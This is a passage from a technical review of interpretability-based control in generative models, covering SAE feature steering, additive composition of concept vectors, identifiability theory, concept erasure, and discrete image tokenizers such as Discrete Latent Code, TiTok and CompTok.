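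One test of how much these edited pictures help used 1,000 features for each of four photo collections and two networks. For each feature, GPT-5.6-Terra compared pairs of similar photographs and chose the one that it judged to activate the feature more. Given examples with high and low activation, it was right 67.9 to 76.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Adding the edited pictures raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points in seven of the eight combinations of collection and network, and lowered it by 0.7 points in the eighth. Seeing a feature's effect therefore adds some information beyond its activation, but the average gain is small.

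When Gu and colleagues raised or lowered a single feature, its measured activity moved in the intended direction in only 64.4 percent of cases. They had more success with features of the vector that summarizes the whole image. They changed these by combining the decoder directions of many features at individual positions, and the target moved as intended in 87.0 percent of cases. When they combined more than 32 features, the target also changed more, relative to other summary features, than it did with a dense direction. Selectivity was poor when they combined only a few.

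This is a reason to doubt that one feature can control a whole object, even when it can detect that object. However, the experiments did not use a text-to-image generator, so they do not show how many features it would take to remove an object cleanly in one.

### The same dispute over language models

Researchers also disagree about whether readable features make good controls in language models, where they have run larger comparisons. The results below all concern adding a topic to a text answer, so they bear only indirectly on removing an object from a picture.

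In 2025, Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model follows an instruction while an intervention steers it toward a concept. Another language model rates the answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and being fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero for any of the three gives zero overall. An intervention therefore scores badly if it forces the concept into the text but makes the text garbled, whereas a similar failure can count as successful removal in UnlearnCanvas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report in *Steering LLMs?* that Wu and colleagues found that SAEs did worse than simple baselines and that prompting worked much better than any intervention. Jørgensen and Hansen note that prompting has an advantage because developers train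 these models to follow instructions.

One response was that the SAEs contained good controls but researchers were picking the wrong features. Arad and colleagues (2025) proposed choosing features by their effect on the model's output. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this method alongside its own version, which measures how much amplifying a feature changes the model's confidence in the most likely next words. The table shows the average AxBench scores, out of 2.

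| Language model | No selection | Arad and colleagues' criterion | Wang and colleagues' criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

Selecting features by their effect on the output raised scores by a large relative amount, but every score remained low. Wang and colleagues also tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which may inflate the gains.

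They trained 90 SAEs, with five designs and six levels of sparsity, mainly to test whether SAEs with more readable features also steer better. They scored readability by having a language model describe a feature from examples and then predict which new texts would activate it. The rank correlation between readability and steering was modest, at 0.298 (95 percent confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419). Ignoring ties, this means that the more readable SAE also steered better in about 65 percent of pairs. The correlation compares whole SAEs, so it does not show whether the most readable features within one SAE steer best.

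Wang and colleagues also report that the correlation vanished after they selected features for their effect. Their evidence is a correlation of −0.069 between readability and the percentage improvement from selection. This shows only that selection did not help readable dictionaries more than others. Readability may still have been related to how well the selected features steered.

Jørgensen and Hansen give the most favorable evidence for SAEs. They matched features to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts by comparing how often each feature was active in posts with and without a tag. They discarded features with little effect on the output, kept the 50 best matches and chose a separate strength for each. In several subject areas, these features steered about as well as LoRA, a baseline that trains a small set of additional weights. These features did worse than prompting, although the paper's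 subtitle claims that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

Selecting features for their effect on the output improved these results only modestly. Features chosen mainly for detecting a labeled topic well could therefore often produce it too, which makes a general split between detection and control less plausible. Part of the improvement over AxBench may come from easier topics, since prompting also scored higher with the new labels. Jørgensen and Hansen could also choose the topics for which their SAEs had the best features, whereas a method tested on UnlearnCanvas must remove every object on the list, including dogs and humans.

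## Can features for different concepts be added together?

Every edit with one feature is a simple composition, because it combines the feature with whatever the prompt describes. A harder test is to add features for two or more concepts at once and check that the image shows all of them.

### The additive hypothesis

Suppose each concept k has its own vector vₖ. According to the additive hypothesis, a picture that contains a set S of concepts corresponds to the sum of their vectors:

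z = Σ vₖ, over all k in S

Adding the vectors of concepts that never appeared together in training should then produce a picture of the new combination.

Adding features for different concepts together works only if the dictionary has a direction for each concept and each direction represents that concept alone. If the direction for "horse" also partly represents grass, adding it to a desert scene will add grass too.

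The generator's later layers must also respond to each vector as if the others were absent. Let F(h) be the output that these layers compute from an activation h, and let a and b be pushes along two decoder directions. The interaction between the pushes is

F(h + a + b) − F(h + a) − F(h + b) + F(h)

If this is zero, the joint edit has exactly the sum of the separate effects. Very small pushes hardly interact in any smooth network, but adding a new object to a picture takes a larger push. A neuron with a threshold, like the one for anime eyes in the earlier example, may respond to both pushes together but to neither alone.

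The changes from adding features also accumulate. If each feature shifts the activation by 15 percent of its typical length and all the directions are at right angles, two features shift it by 21 percent and ten by 47 percent. Several mild edits can therefore combine to take the generator well outside its normal range. Overlapping directions can make this worse. A plain sum also does not record which object each attribute belongs to.

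### A block of numbers for each concept

In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (February 2026), El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues built a dictionary around the additive hypothesis. They started with a list of hair and eye colors, poses, held objects such as a gun or a coffee cup, and places such as a boat or a bar. Each concept on the list has its own block of ten coordinates in a long sparse vector. If a prompt contains the concept, the block holds ten learned numbers, which are the same in every such prompt. Otherwise, the block is all zeros.

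The researchers wrote about 1,500 prompts and computed their embeddings with the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 3.5. The embeddings form the columns of a matrix X, and the sparse vectors form the columns of a matrix Y. Training adjusts a decoder matrix W and the learned numbers in Y to minimize

‖X − Wσ(Y)‖

where σ is a simple function such as ReLU. There is no encoder to train, because the list of concepts in each prompt already determines which blocks are active. Training took about 12 minutes on one GPU and left the image generator unchanged.

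Removing a concept means setting its block to zero, and inserting one means filling its block with the learned numbers. A swap removes one concept and inserts another. The decoder then converts the edited vector into a new prompt embedding, and the generator makes a picture from it.

A small example with made-up numbers shows a swap from brown to blond hair, using two coordinates per block instead of ten and embeddings with three entries. Brown hair has decoder columns (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) and learned numbers 1 and 0.5, so its block contributes 1·(2, 0, 0) + 0.5·(0, 2, 0) = (2, 1, 0) to the embedding. The other contributions are calculated the same way from their own columns.

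| Block | Contribution when active | Coordinates before the swap | Coordinates after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown hair | (2, 1, 0) | 1, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Blond hair | (1, 2, 1) | 0, 0 | 0.5, 1 |
| Blue eyes | (0, 1, 2) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| On a boat | (2, 0, 1) | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **Decoded embedding** | | **(4, 2, 3)** | **(3, 3, 4)** |

The swap changes the embedding by (−1, 1, 1), which is the blond contribution minus the brown one. The change would be the same for a girl with black eyes on a horse. The method therefore assumes the additive hypothesis, and training only finds the best vector for each concept. This is in effect a linear regression that estimates how much each concept adds to a prompt embedding.

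In this version of the method, larger blocks cannot express anything new. The ten numbers for a concept never vary, so its block always contributes the same vector, which a block with one coordinate could also contribute. El Harzli and colleagues suggest that larger blocks may separate concepts more finely. Larger blocks could help in a version with an encoder, which the researchers describe but did not train, because the numbers in a block could then differ between prompts.

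Swapping features is also better justified than removing them. Every published example prompt names one hair color and one eye color. If all the training prompts do, one could add any vector u to every hair contribution and subtract it from every eye contribution without changing any reconstruction. In that case, the data can't determine which block should carry content that all the prompts share, such as "a girl". When one hair color is swapped for another, u cancels out, but zeroing the hair block without replacing it may also remove some of this shared content.

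### Testing combinations left out of training

To test composition, El Harzli and colleagues took prompts about a girl with brown hair and blue eyes, on horseback or on a boat, and swapped brown for blond. They had left blond girls with blue eyes in those settings out of the training prompts. They checked more than 50 images and found that the hair color had changed correctly in every one. If the images were independent, a true success rate below 94 percent would be unlikely to produce 50 successes out of 50, so the sample is large enough for this one task.

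Other published pictures show up to three edits applied in sequence. In one series, the researchers remove a gun, turn blond hair brown and put a coffee in a girl's hand. They acknowledge that some edits also change other parts of the picture, but they don't report how often this happens.

The withheld combinations tested less than a new pairing of two concepts would. One of the published edits starts from a training prompt about a blond girl with blue eyes in a car, so the decoder had been trained on blond hair with blue eyes, but not with the person on a boat or a horse. The success count also covers only hair color, whereas a test of composition would count the images in which the hair, eyes and setting were all correct.

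A larger problem is that the combination was new only to the small decoder. Stable Diffusion 3.5 was almost certainly trained on pictures of blond people with blue eyes on boats, and it could make another from an ordinary prompt. The experiment usefully shows that the text encoder's embeddings are close enough to additive that a sum of concept vectors can replace a written prompt, but it doesn't show that the generator can draw combinations it has never seen.

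El Harzli and colleagues note that hair color may also be an easy case, because the embedding may represent it in a way that a linear method can readily change. The prompts probably help too, since all the published ones follow the same sentence pattern and a given concept therefore tends to affect the same part of the embedding each time.

### Comparisons that would settle the question

El Harzli and colleagues did not compare their method with other ways of editing. The most informative baseline would be the difference between two prompt embeddings. For example, one can subtract the embedding of "a brown-haired girl on a boat" from that of "a blond girl on a boat" and add the result to the embedding of any other prompt about a brown-haired girl. If the other concepts are equally common in the blond and brown training prompts, the regression's swap vector is the average blond embedding minus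 the average brown one. The trained decoder would then have no advantage over a subtraction that needs no training.

Kamenetsky and colleagues made a similar comparison for their unsupervised SAE, which also works on the output of a T5 text encoder. Moving a prompt's embedding directly toward that of the edited prompt changed the image too little in one example and altered things that should have stayed the same in another. Directions from the SAE made the intended changes and preserved the person's identity. This suggests that an SAE can improve on plain differences between embeddings, but the evidence is two pairs of pictures, each with a single edit.

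Two more comparisons would help evaluate the supervised dictionary. Decoding an unedited prompt would show how many of the side effects come from imperfect reconstruction, since the method replaces the whole embedding with the decoder's output. Writing the new combination as an ordinary prompt would show what the generator can do without the dictionary. If the generator regularly fails to draw a combination from a prompt but succeeds when someone adds the concept vectors, the vectors contribute something that the prompt does not.

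### What it takes to separate two concepts

El Harzli and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect their concepts to combine well, based on neural collapse. This is a pattern in trained classifiers in which the vectors for each class gather around one point and the points for different classes spread out evenly. Theorists study it with a simplified model in which the vectors are free parameters instead of a network's output, and gradient descent in that model tends to push the vectors apart. The blocks in the supervised dictionary are free parameters too, so the researchers expect the learned numbers for different concepts to become nearly uncorrelated, which would reduce interference.

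The argument has a gap because interference depends on the angle between the decoded contributions, such as (1, 2, 1) for blond hair and (0, 1, 2) for blue eyes in the example above. The angle between the two blocks has no effect on the embedding, since their numbers multiply different columns of the decoder. The decoder is trained to match the text encoder's embeddings, so an accurate decoder will reproduce any overlap between the encoder's vectors for the two concepts. The paper reports no measurements of either angle.

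Whether training can separate two concepts depends on the data. If guns and hats appear only together in the training prompts, the loss depends only on the sum of their contributions, so no amount of training can determine how much each contributes. *Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) develops a general theory of when concepts can be separated. In its example, knights and horses always appear together in the training data, so the model learns them as a single concept.

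Their theory concerns identifiability. Hidden concepts are identifiable if any model that fits the data must contain the same ones. Formally, each learned variable Ẑᵢ must be a function of exactly one true variable,

Ẑᵢ = hᵢ(Zπ(i))

where π only changes the order of the variables and hᵢ is invertible, so no information is lost. Kong and colleagues assume that abstract concepts arise from arrangements of simpler parts, as a bicycle does from wheels, a frame and handlebars. They also adopt a principle called causal minimality, which favors the simplest causal model that explains the data. Here, that means few links between parts and wholes.

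Their theorem requires four conditions:

- The image contains full information about the concepts, with a smooth, reversible mapping between the image on one side and the concepts plus independent noise on the other.
- The probabilities of different arrangements of parts vary smoothly.
- Changing a whole changes the probabilities of its parts in enough different ways. With n parts, this takes at least n + 1 values of the whole whose effects are linearly independent.
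- Each part belongs to some set of wholes that have only that part in common.

For example, if a bicycle and a car share only wheels, comparing them isolates "wheel". But comparisons can't isolate "handlebars" if everything with handlebars also has wheels.

The theorem assumes that the real process satisfies all four conditions. It also assumes that the learned model satisfies the first two, generates exactly the same distribution of images as the real process, and gives no concept more parts than it really has. Under these assumptions, the learned concepts match the true ones one for one. The proof first uses the words of the prompt to identify groups of visual concepts that they influence. It then uses overlaps between the groups to isolate single concepts, and repeats the process at the next level down with these concepts in place of the words.

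Kong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check these assumptions directly for real images. The theorem also limits the number of links between concepts, while an SAE limits how many features are active at once. The researchers treat the second limit as an approximation of the first. Even identifiability would not make features additive, because the function hᵢ can be nonlinear, so doubling a feature may not double its visible effect, and two perfectly separated features may still interact inside the generator.

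Kong and colleagues trained SAEs with 5,120 features on Stable Diffusion 1.4 at three noise levels. They recorded which features were most active in about 10,000 images and used a standard causal discovery method, the PC algorithm, to infer links between levels. In one graph, a feature for a cat's whole face links to features for parts of the face and then to one for the eyes. Steering the face feature changed the whole face and the fur pattern, while steering the eye feature changed only the eyes.

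They tested how sparsity affects the features on 100 pictures of pandas, using SAEs with 4, 10 or 100 active features at the middle noise level. The average overlap between the features' regions was 0.108, 0.089 and 0.235, respectively, and together the features covered 26, 48 and 37 percent of the picture. The features were clearly less distinct when 100 were active, but the difference in overlap between 4 and 10 is much smaller than the variation between pictures. These results support using sparsity to get distinct features, though such features are not necessarily the theorem's true concepts.

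### Measured combinations of SAE features

To test addition directly, researchers could generate four pictures from each prompt and noise sample: one without intervention, one with feature A added, one with feature B added, and one with both. They would then use independent detectors to check for each concept. If A and B each appear in 80 percent of pictures when added alone, and they don't affect each other, both should appear in about 64 percent of the pictures where both are added. A much lower figure would indicate interference.

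Published benchmarks for unsupervised SAEs mostly don't test whether features for different concepts can be added together. Xu and colleagues limit each edit to one feature so that they can compare dictionaries fairly. RIEBench transfers up to 160 features at once, but they all contribute to a single change, such as turning a bunny into a pig.

Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, comes closer by inserting one object's features inside another object's outline. The experiment uses the SDXL Turbo dictionaries of Surkov and colleagues and 20 objects from UnlearnCanvas. For each object, Baker ranks features by how much more active they are on that object than on the others, then keeps the smallest set that lets a simple classifier detect the object nearly as well as the full dictionary does. Baker then inserts the decoder directions of these features, weighted by each feature's average activity, into pictures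 of the other 19 objects. In one example, sandwich features are inserted into the region occupied by a bear.

The score divides the average change in a classifier's output for the inserted object by the average change in its outputs for the other 19 objects. A score of 1 would mean that the output for the inserted object changed no more than the others did on average. Baker's method scored 1.6 to 2.6, depending on how it set the strength, so the added features had a fairly specific effect. But the score does not show whether both objects are in the picture. The bear is only one of the 19 other objects, so an edit that replaces it with a sandwich could still score well. The score also uses absolute changes, so a fall in the output for "sandwich" counts as much as a rise.

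Kong and colleagues steered features for different concepts together. To get a new drink without ice, they strengthened a feature for the whole cup at the highest of their three noise levels and subtracted a feature for ice cubes at the middle one. They made a similar edit to a dog with a crown. These results are individual pictures without scores, and each edit combines an addition with a subtraction instead of adding two new concepts.

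They also scored an edit that replaces a rock with a textured tree stump. Their graph represents the stump and its texture separately. The edited image had a CLIP similarity of 0.31 to the text, compared with 0.29 for SAEs used without the hierarchy. An ordinary prompt also reached 0.31, though the edited image stayed slightly closer to the original. A single similarity score for the whole description doesn't show whether the stump and the texture both appeared.

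### Removing several concepts at once

Researchers have more data on removing several concepts than on adding them. For example, Cassano and colleagues used SAEmnesia to remove nine objects. Joint removal is a weaker test of addition because the concepts don't have to fit together in one scene.

*Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) suggests that edits combine better when they act on different parts of the network. It uses SAEs to erase concepts from individual blocks of a generator. Nudity and Van Gogh's style were in different blocks, and combining the two edited blocks suppressed each concept about as well as editing its block alone. Churches and parachutes were in the same block, so the researchers erased one after the other. Both stayed suppressed, but the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much the statistics of two sets of pictures differ, rose to 66.61 for five other kinds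 of object. The two pairs also differ in subject matter, so the shared block may not be the only cause.

When features simply add together, it is hard to remove one specific combination of concepts. If a cartoon dog is just "dog" plus "cartoon", the dictionary has no feature specific to cartoon dogs, so subtracting both vectors will also affect cartoon flowers and dogs in other styles. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* shows this kind of damage with SAeUron, where removing cartoon dogs also degraded cartoon flowers.

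The paper addresses this by treating each combination as a separate concept, so that training separates the SAE's coefficients for two combinations even if they share a style or an object. This makes selective removal easier but can require many more concepts than adding features does. With 20 objects and 50 styles, an additive dictionary needs 70 concepts, while a complete list of combinations has 1,000.

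### Adding other kinds of direction

Some of the clearest measurements come from methods that don't use an SAE. *SHIFT* (2026) computes a direction for each concept from the difference in activations between prompts with and without it. It then sums the directions for seven categories, including violence and self-harm, to suppress all of them in FLUX.1 Schnell. The share of images that a classifier flagged as inappropriate fell from 40.6 to 14.0 percent, and image quality changed little by the study's measures.

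The method adds the directions after multiplying each one by the similarity between the prompt and the concept, or by zero if the similarity is negative. It might therefore steer a prompt about a street fight strongly away from violence and hardly at all away from the other categories. The researchers consider this weighting essential for limiting interference when they combine concepts, which suggests that adding all seven directions at full strength would work less well.

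Concepts can also be added at the network's output. *Omni-Attribute* (2025) takes attributes from several reference images and runs the generator separately for each. It subtracts the unconditional prediction from each result, then adds the weighted differences to the prediction for the prompt. The concepts can't interact inside the network during a denoising step, but they all affect the partly denoised image that the next step receives. Each concept requires an extra pass through the network. Comparing this method with adding SAE features for the same concepts would help show whether failures come from the features or from interactions in later layers.

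*General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) comes closest to testing addition directly. The researchers built directions for single attributes of faces, such as gender, age and hair color, and combined them in pairs. They used a classifier to check whether each image matched the requested pair. Accuracy averaged 89.7 percent over eight pairs, compared with 78.8 percent for an earlier method, and reached 100 percent for old men and for young women.

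Blond men make up only 1 percent of CelebA, the generator's training data, and 97 percent of the blond people in it are women, so a direction for blond hair can also make a face look more female. The success rate for blond men was much lower, at 68.4 percent, though still above the earlier method's 46.7 percent. The directions can therefore often produce a rare combination, but the training data included some examples of it.

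## Do generators conditioned on discrete image tokens compose better?

People can describe new things by rearranging familiar words. In *Compositional Discrete Latent Code for High Fidelity, Productive Diffusion Models*, Lavoie, Noukhovitch and Courville (2025) tried to represent images with parts that can be rearranged in the same way. Their Discrete Latent Code is a sequence of 512 tokens that an encoder computes from an image. A diffusion transformer takes this code as input instead of a caption or class label. Unlike SAE features, tokens don't vary in strength, so combining two images means choosing which tokens to take from each.

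### From a picture to 512 symbols

The encoder is a version of DINOv2, which learns from pictures without using labels (self-supervised learning). It summarizes a picture x as a vector e(x). For each position i from 1 to 512, it multiplies this vector by a learned matrix Wᵢ to get 256 scores, and converts the scores into probabilities:

Sᵢ = softmax(e(x) · Wᵢ / τ)

The temperature τ sets how strongly the probabilities favor the highest score. The token at position i is the symbol with the highest probability. Each position has its own matrix, so symbol 7 can mean something different at the first position than at the second. During training, the encoder uses the probabilities, which change smoothly, and it switches to single symbols only afterward.

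The number of possible codes is

256⁵¹² = (2⁸)⁵¹² = 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ ≈ 10¹²³³

The paper prints 512²⁵⁶, which swaps the base and the exponent. A code with 32 positions and 4,096 possible symbols at each uses the same number of scores, 131,072, but allows only about 10¹¹⁶ sequences. In the experiments, longer codes took more training but gave better pictures. The number of sequences is only an upper limit on what the code can express, because the generator may not produce a sensible picture from every one.

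To make a picture from scratch, a second model first generates a code, starting with all 512 positions masked and filling them in over 4,096 steps. The diffusion transformer then turns the code into a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. Both models were trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Mixing the codes of two pictures

Lavoie and colleagues tested composition by mixing the codes of two pictures from different classes, such as a Komondor (a dog with a corded white coat) and a plate of carbonara. For each of the 512 positions, they picked the token from one picture or the other at random. For comparison, they tested two generators that take continuous embeddings, averaging the two pictures' embeddings instead. One used ordinary DINOv2 embeddings. The other, an earlier system called RCG, passes embeddings through a random, untrained network.

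The published pictures from mixed codes show a variety of dogs with pasta-like fur. RCG mostly produced pasta, while the averaged DINOv2 embedding produced dogs in pasta that all looked much alike. To measure the variety, the researchers generated 8,192 pictures and computed their Vendi score, averaging over ten random pairs of source pictures:

| Input to the generator | Vendi score | Standard deviation across pairs |
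|---|---|---|
| Randomly mixed codes | 13.2 | 0.8 |
| Averaged DINOv2 embeddings | 9.6 | 1.3 |
| Averaged RCG embeddings | 4.2 | 0.9 |

The Vendi score is roughly the number of distinct kinds of picture in a set. It starts from a table of similarities between all n pictures, divides the table by n and finds its eigenvalues λ. The score is

exp(−Σ λ log λ)

This score equals 1 if all n pictures are identical and n if no two have anything in common. It does not measure whether dogs or pasta appear, so a set could score well if it contained only separate pictures of dogs and pasta, or if it showed neither. The comparison therefore supports the claim that mixed codes give more varied pictures, but the evidence that both concepts are present is a handful of selected examples. Running a classifier for each source class on the same pictures would have measured how often both appear together.

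Even the difference in variety may not come from discreteness. Averaging two embeddings gives every picture for that pair the same input, so the pictures differ only in their noise, whereas random mixing gives a new code each time. If every picture had its own mix, as the method's description suggests, the generator received thousands of different mixed codes but only one averaged embedding. A fairer baseline would also mix the continuous embeddings at random, taking each coordinate from one picture or the other.

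A second experiment comes closer to testing a combination missing from the training data. Lavoie and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on 9 million captioned pictures to write codes from prompts. The diffusion transformer, trained only on ImageNet, then generated "a teapot on a mountain" from such a code. The researchers looked up the five ImageNet pictures closest to each result and found no teapots on mountains. This is good evidence that the generator can place a familiar object in a new setting. But the experiment covers only three prompts, with no success rate and no comparison with continuous embeddings, so it can't show that discrete tokens were the reason.

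### The generator receives an average

The diffusion transformer doesn't process the code as a sequence. It looks up a learned vector for each of the 512 tokens and averages them into one. If E(i, s) is the vector for symbol s at position i, the input is

v = (1/512) · [E(1, T₁) + E(2, T₂) + … + E(512, T₅₁₂)]

This average is a single continuous vector, equal to the sum in the additive hypothesis divided by 512. If all positions share one lookup table, the average also discards the order of the tokens.

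Mixing codes is therefore closely related to averaging. Let v_A and v_B be the inputs for the two pictures. Each position has an equal chance of contributing A's vector or B's, so over many random mixes the average input is exactly (v_A + v_B)/2, the midpoint between the two pictures. A small example with made-up numbers uses four positions and vectors with two entries:

| Position | Picture A | Picture B | First mix | Opposite mix |
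|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | A: (4, 0) | B: (0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 4) | (4, 0) | B: (4, 0) | A: (0, 4) |
| 3 | (4, 4) | (0, 0) | A: (4, 4) | B: (0, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 0) | (4, 4) | B: (4, 4) | A: (0, 0) |
| **Average** | **(2, 2)** | **(2, 1)** | **(4, 2)** | **(0, 1)** |

The midpoint of A and B is (2, 1.5), and so is the midpoint of the two mixes, but neither mix lies between A and B. Random mixing therefore gives the average of A and B plus a random displacement.

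The size of the displacement depends on how A and B differ. Suppose their vectors differ by a length d at each of the 512 positions. If these differences point in unrelated directions, A, B and a typical mix all lie about d/45 from the midpoint. If the differences all point the same way, A and B lie d/2 from the midpoint, but a typical mix is still only about d/45 away, so mixing gives nearly the same result as averaging.

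This makes it harder to credit discreteness with the composition. Discreteness might help because every token in a mixed code is familiar to the generator from training, but the same would be true of coordinates copied from two real continuous embeddings. The comparison also changes the encoder's training, the form of the embedding and the way of combining pictures at once. Feeding (v_A + v_B)/2 to the same diffusion transformer would separate the effects of two of these changes. If the pictures still combined both concepts but became less varied, additive vectors would explain the combination and random mixing would explain the variety.

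### Where discreteness does help

The evidence for discrete codes is stronger on image quality. Lavoie and colleagues measured this with FID, for which lower is better, both with and without classifier-free guidance:

| System | How it gets its input | FID without guidance | FID with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete Latent Code | Generates a code | 2.00 | 1.59 |
| RCG | Generates a continuous embedding | 3.44 | 2.15 |
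| DiT-XL/2 | Receives a class label | 9.62 | 2.27 |
| REPA | Receives a class label | 5.90 | 1.42 |

The figure of 1.59 was a record in 2025 for generating ImageNet images without labels. DiT-XL/2 is the same diffusion transformer conditioned on labels instead of codes, and REPA improves the training of such a transformer by aligning its activations with DINOv2's.

The main advantage of the discrete codes was that another model could learn to generate realistic ones, which explains part of the gain. When the researchers encoded real pictures and regenerated them, continuous DINOv2 embeddings gave an FID of 2.12 and discrete codes 4.09, so the continuous embeddings described the pictures better. When a model had to generate the description first, the FID rose to 37.90 with continuous embeddings but only to 4.21 with codes. RCG reached 4.89 with continuous embeddings, so discrete codes aren't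 the only solution, but RCG's random network removed nearly all the class information that a simple classifier could detect.

Later results don't show a clear advantage for discrete tokens. *Composable Visual Tokenizers with Generator-Free Diagnostics of Learnability* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, February 2026) reported an FID of 1.60 for a generator that uses continuous tokens and class labels. Its comparison also lists MaskBit, which uses discrete tokens, at 1.52. Both generators receive labels, so neither figure is directly comparable with 1.59, and FID doesn't measure whether a picture combines the right concepts.

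Discrete tokens can also keep edited pictures realistic. In *Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training*, Lao Beyer, Li and colleagues (2025) used TiTok, a tokenizer that compresses a picture into as few as 32 tokens. Without a separate generator, they adjusted the tokens step by step until the decoded picture matched a prompt according to CLIP. The FID (lower is better) was 15.1 with discrete tokens and 33.2 with a version of TiTok trained on continuous tokens. The continuous version produced less realistic pictures, though they matched the prompts slightly better when measured independently with SigLIP. Skipping the rounding to the nearest discrete token during the search raised the discrete version's FID only to 17.1, so most of the benefit seems to come from training the decoder on discrete tokens.

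### A code that mixes well may still be unreadable

Mixing requires that most combinations of tokens give a plausible picture. Editing by hand also requires a person to know which token to change and what the change will do. Suppose every position in a code for faces held some blend of age, hair and lighting. Mixing two codes could produce convincing new faces, but nobody could find a token for blond hair. The strength of the supervised concept blocks in the previous section is instead editing by hand, because a person named each block in advance.

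Discrete Latent Codes don't come with a list of what each token means. The 512 tokens are trained to describe an image well together, and nothing pushes any single token to represent a nameable property. Because the token vectors are averaged, replacing one token changes the generator's input by only 1/512 of the difference between the old and new vectors. A visible edit would probably need many replacements.

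TiTok represents an image with only 32 tokens, so each one matters more, and a token's position partly indicates what it encodes. Lao Beyer and colleagues used CLIP to sort ImageNet pictures into groups that differed in one property, such as a blurred or sharp background, then computed each group's average token vector at each position. For several properties, the averages differed strongly between groups at a few positions and barely at most others. To test whether a position controlled the property linked to it, the researchers replaced its token with each of the 4,096 symbols in turn and kept the one that changed the picture most. The changes mostly matched the linked property.

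This makes it possible to edit a picture by replacing its token at the "blur" position with the one from another picture. Such copying worked for background blur, lighting and sharpness in almost any picture, even when the source was an unrelated photograph that someone had blurred artificially. Copying a pose worked only sometimes. The interpretable unit here is the position, since the 4,096 possible tokens at each position have no labels. The positions that work well control the look of the whole picture, while an edit such as adding a hat would need control over the picture's content.

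In tokenizers that divide a picture into a grid, a token's position only determines its location in the picture, so any meaning has to be in the symbols. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Centric Token Interpretation for Vector-Quantized Generative Models*, looked for this meaning in combinations of symbols. Because the most frequent symbols in pictures of a concept often depict its usual background, they trained a classifier to recognize the concept from the tokens' vectors, measured how strongly each token affected the classifier's output, and kept the symbols that ranked highly in many pictures.

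They used the resulting sets to look for bias. For the neutral prompt "doctor", symbols associated with white doctors appeared 8.55 times per picture and those associated with Black doctors 2.32 times. This is detection, in the sense used for SAE features. A set of symbols can reveal a concept without being enough to generate it, because the decoder's output also depends on the symbols' arrangement and neighbors.

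Recent tokenizers described as steerable may offer a different kind of control. *Semantically Steerable Image Tokenization* (de Goede, Derakhshani and colleagues, 2026) introduces GIST, which lets the user set how much of a picture's meaning and pixel detail compression must preserve. A butterfly can remain recognizable with 16 tokens, but the user can't turn it into a moth by changing this setting.

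### Training on swapped tokens

Tokenizers usually learn only to rebuild real pictures, so nothing in their training prepares the decoder for a mixture. CompTok, the tokenizer that Zhao and colleagues developed, includes mixtures in its training. It encodes a picture as 256 tokens, each a list of 16 continuous numbers, and a diffusion model decodes them. Three additions to the usual training are meant to make the tokens composable:

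- A recognition network Q looks at a decoded picture and tries to recover the tokens behind it. The loss is −Σₖ log Q(zₖ | picture), so the decoder does badly if it ignores a token.
- Training replaces some of picture A's tokens with those from the same positions in picture B, decodes the mixture and asks Q to recover the mixed tokens.
- No correct picture exists for a mixture, so a further network learns to distinguish decoded pictures from real ones, and the decoder learns to fool it.

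The researchers removed each addition in turn. One of their measures, mode connectivity, checks whether pictures stay realistic as the tokens move in a straight line from those of one picture to those of a similar one. It is the lower of the two endpoints' realism losses divided by the highest loss along the path, so 1 means that no picture on the path is less realistic than the better endpoint.

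| Version | Mode connectivity | FID of a generator trained on the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full CompTok | 0.74 | 1.60 |
| Without token recovery for real pictures | 0.71 | 2.45 |
| Without token recovery for mixtures | 0.62 | 2.68 |
| Without the realism network | 0.67 | 2.71 |

Recovering the tokens of mixtures mattered most for connectivity, as intended. However, moving gradually between similar pictures is a much easier test than swapping tokens between a zebra and a dog. The measure also computes its realism loss with the kind of network that CompTok trains its decoder to fool, which could favor CompTok over other tokenizers. Even so, a discrete version of TiTok scored 0.75.

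The evidence for edits is a set of example images. In one, tokens from a zebra put stripes on a dog while the dog keeps its shape, whereas other tokenizers produce blurry blends. Zhao and colleagues give no success rate for such swaps. The training also does not ensure that a person could predict the result of a swap, because the recovery loss is low whenever Q can recover a token from the image, even from a faint texture that nobody would notice. A user who wants the stripes still has to find out by trial and error which of the 256 tokens carry them.

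CompTok uses continuous tokens, so its results are evidence that a tokenizer can learn to tolerate token swaps without discrete symbols. A controlled test would train a discrete version the same way and compare how often a swap transfers the intended property in each version.

### Combining probabilities over tokens

Instead of mixing finished codes, one can combine conditions while the generator is still choosing the tokens. Stirling, Willcocks and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Image Generation with Composed Parallel Token Prediction*, published such a method in April 2026. Their generator begins with every token masked. At each step it predicts a probability for each symbol at each masked position, fills in some positions and repeats. To combine conditions c₁ to cₙ, it makes one prediction for each condition and one with no condition, then multiplies them:

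P(x | c₁, …, cₙ) ∝ P(x) · [P(x | c₁)/P(x)] · … · [P(x | cₙ)/P(x)]

Each ratio shows how much a condition raises or lowers the probability of a symbol. Users can also give each condition a weight wᵢ:

log P(x | c₁, …, cₙ) = log P(x) + Σ wᵢ [log P(x | cᵢ) − log P(x)] + constant

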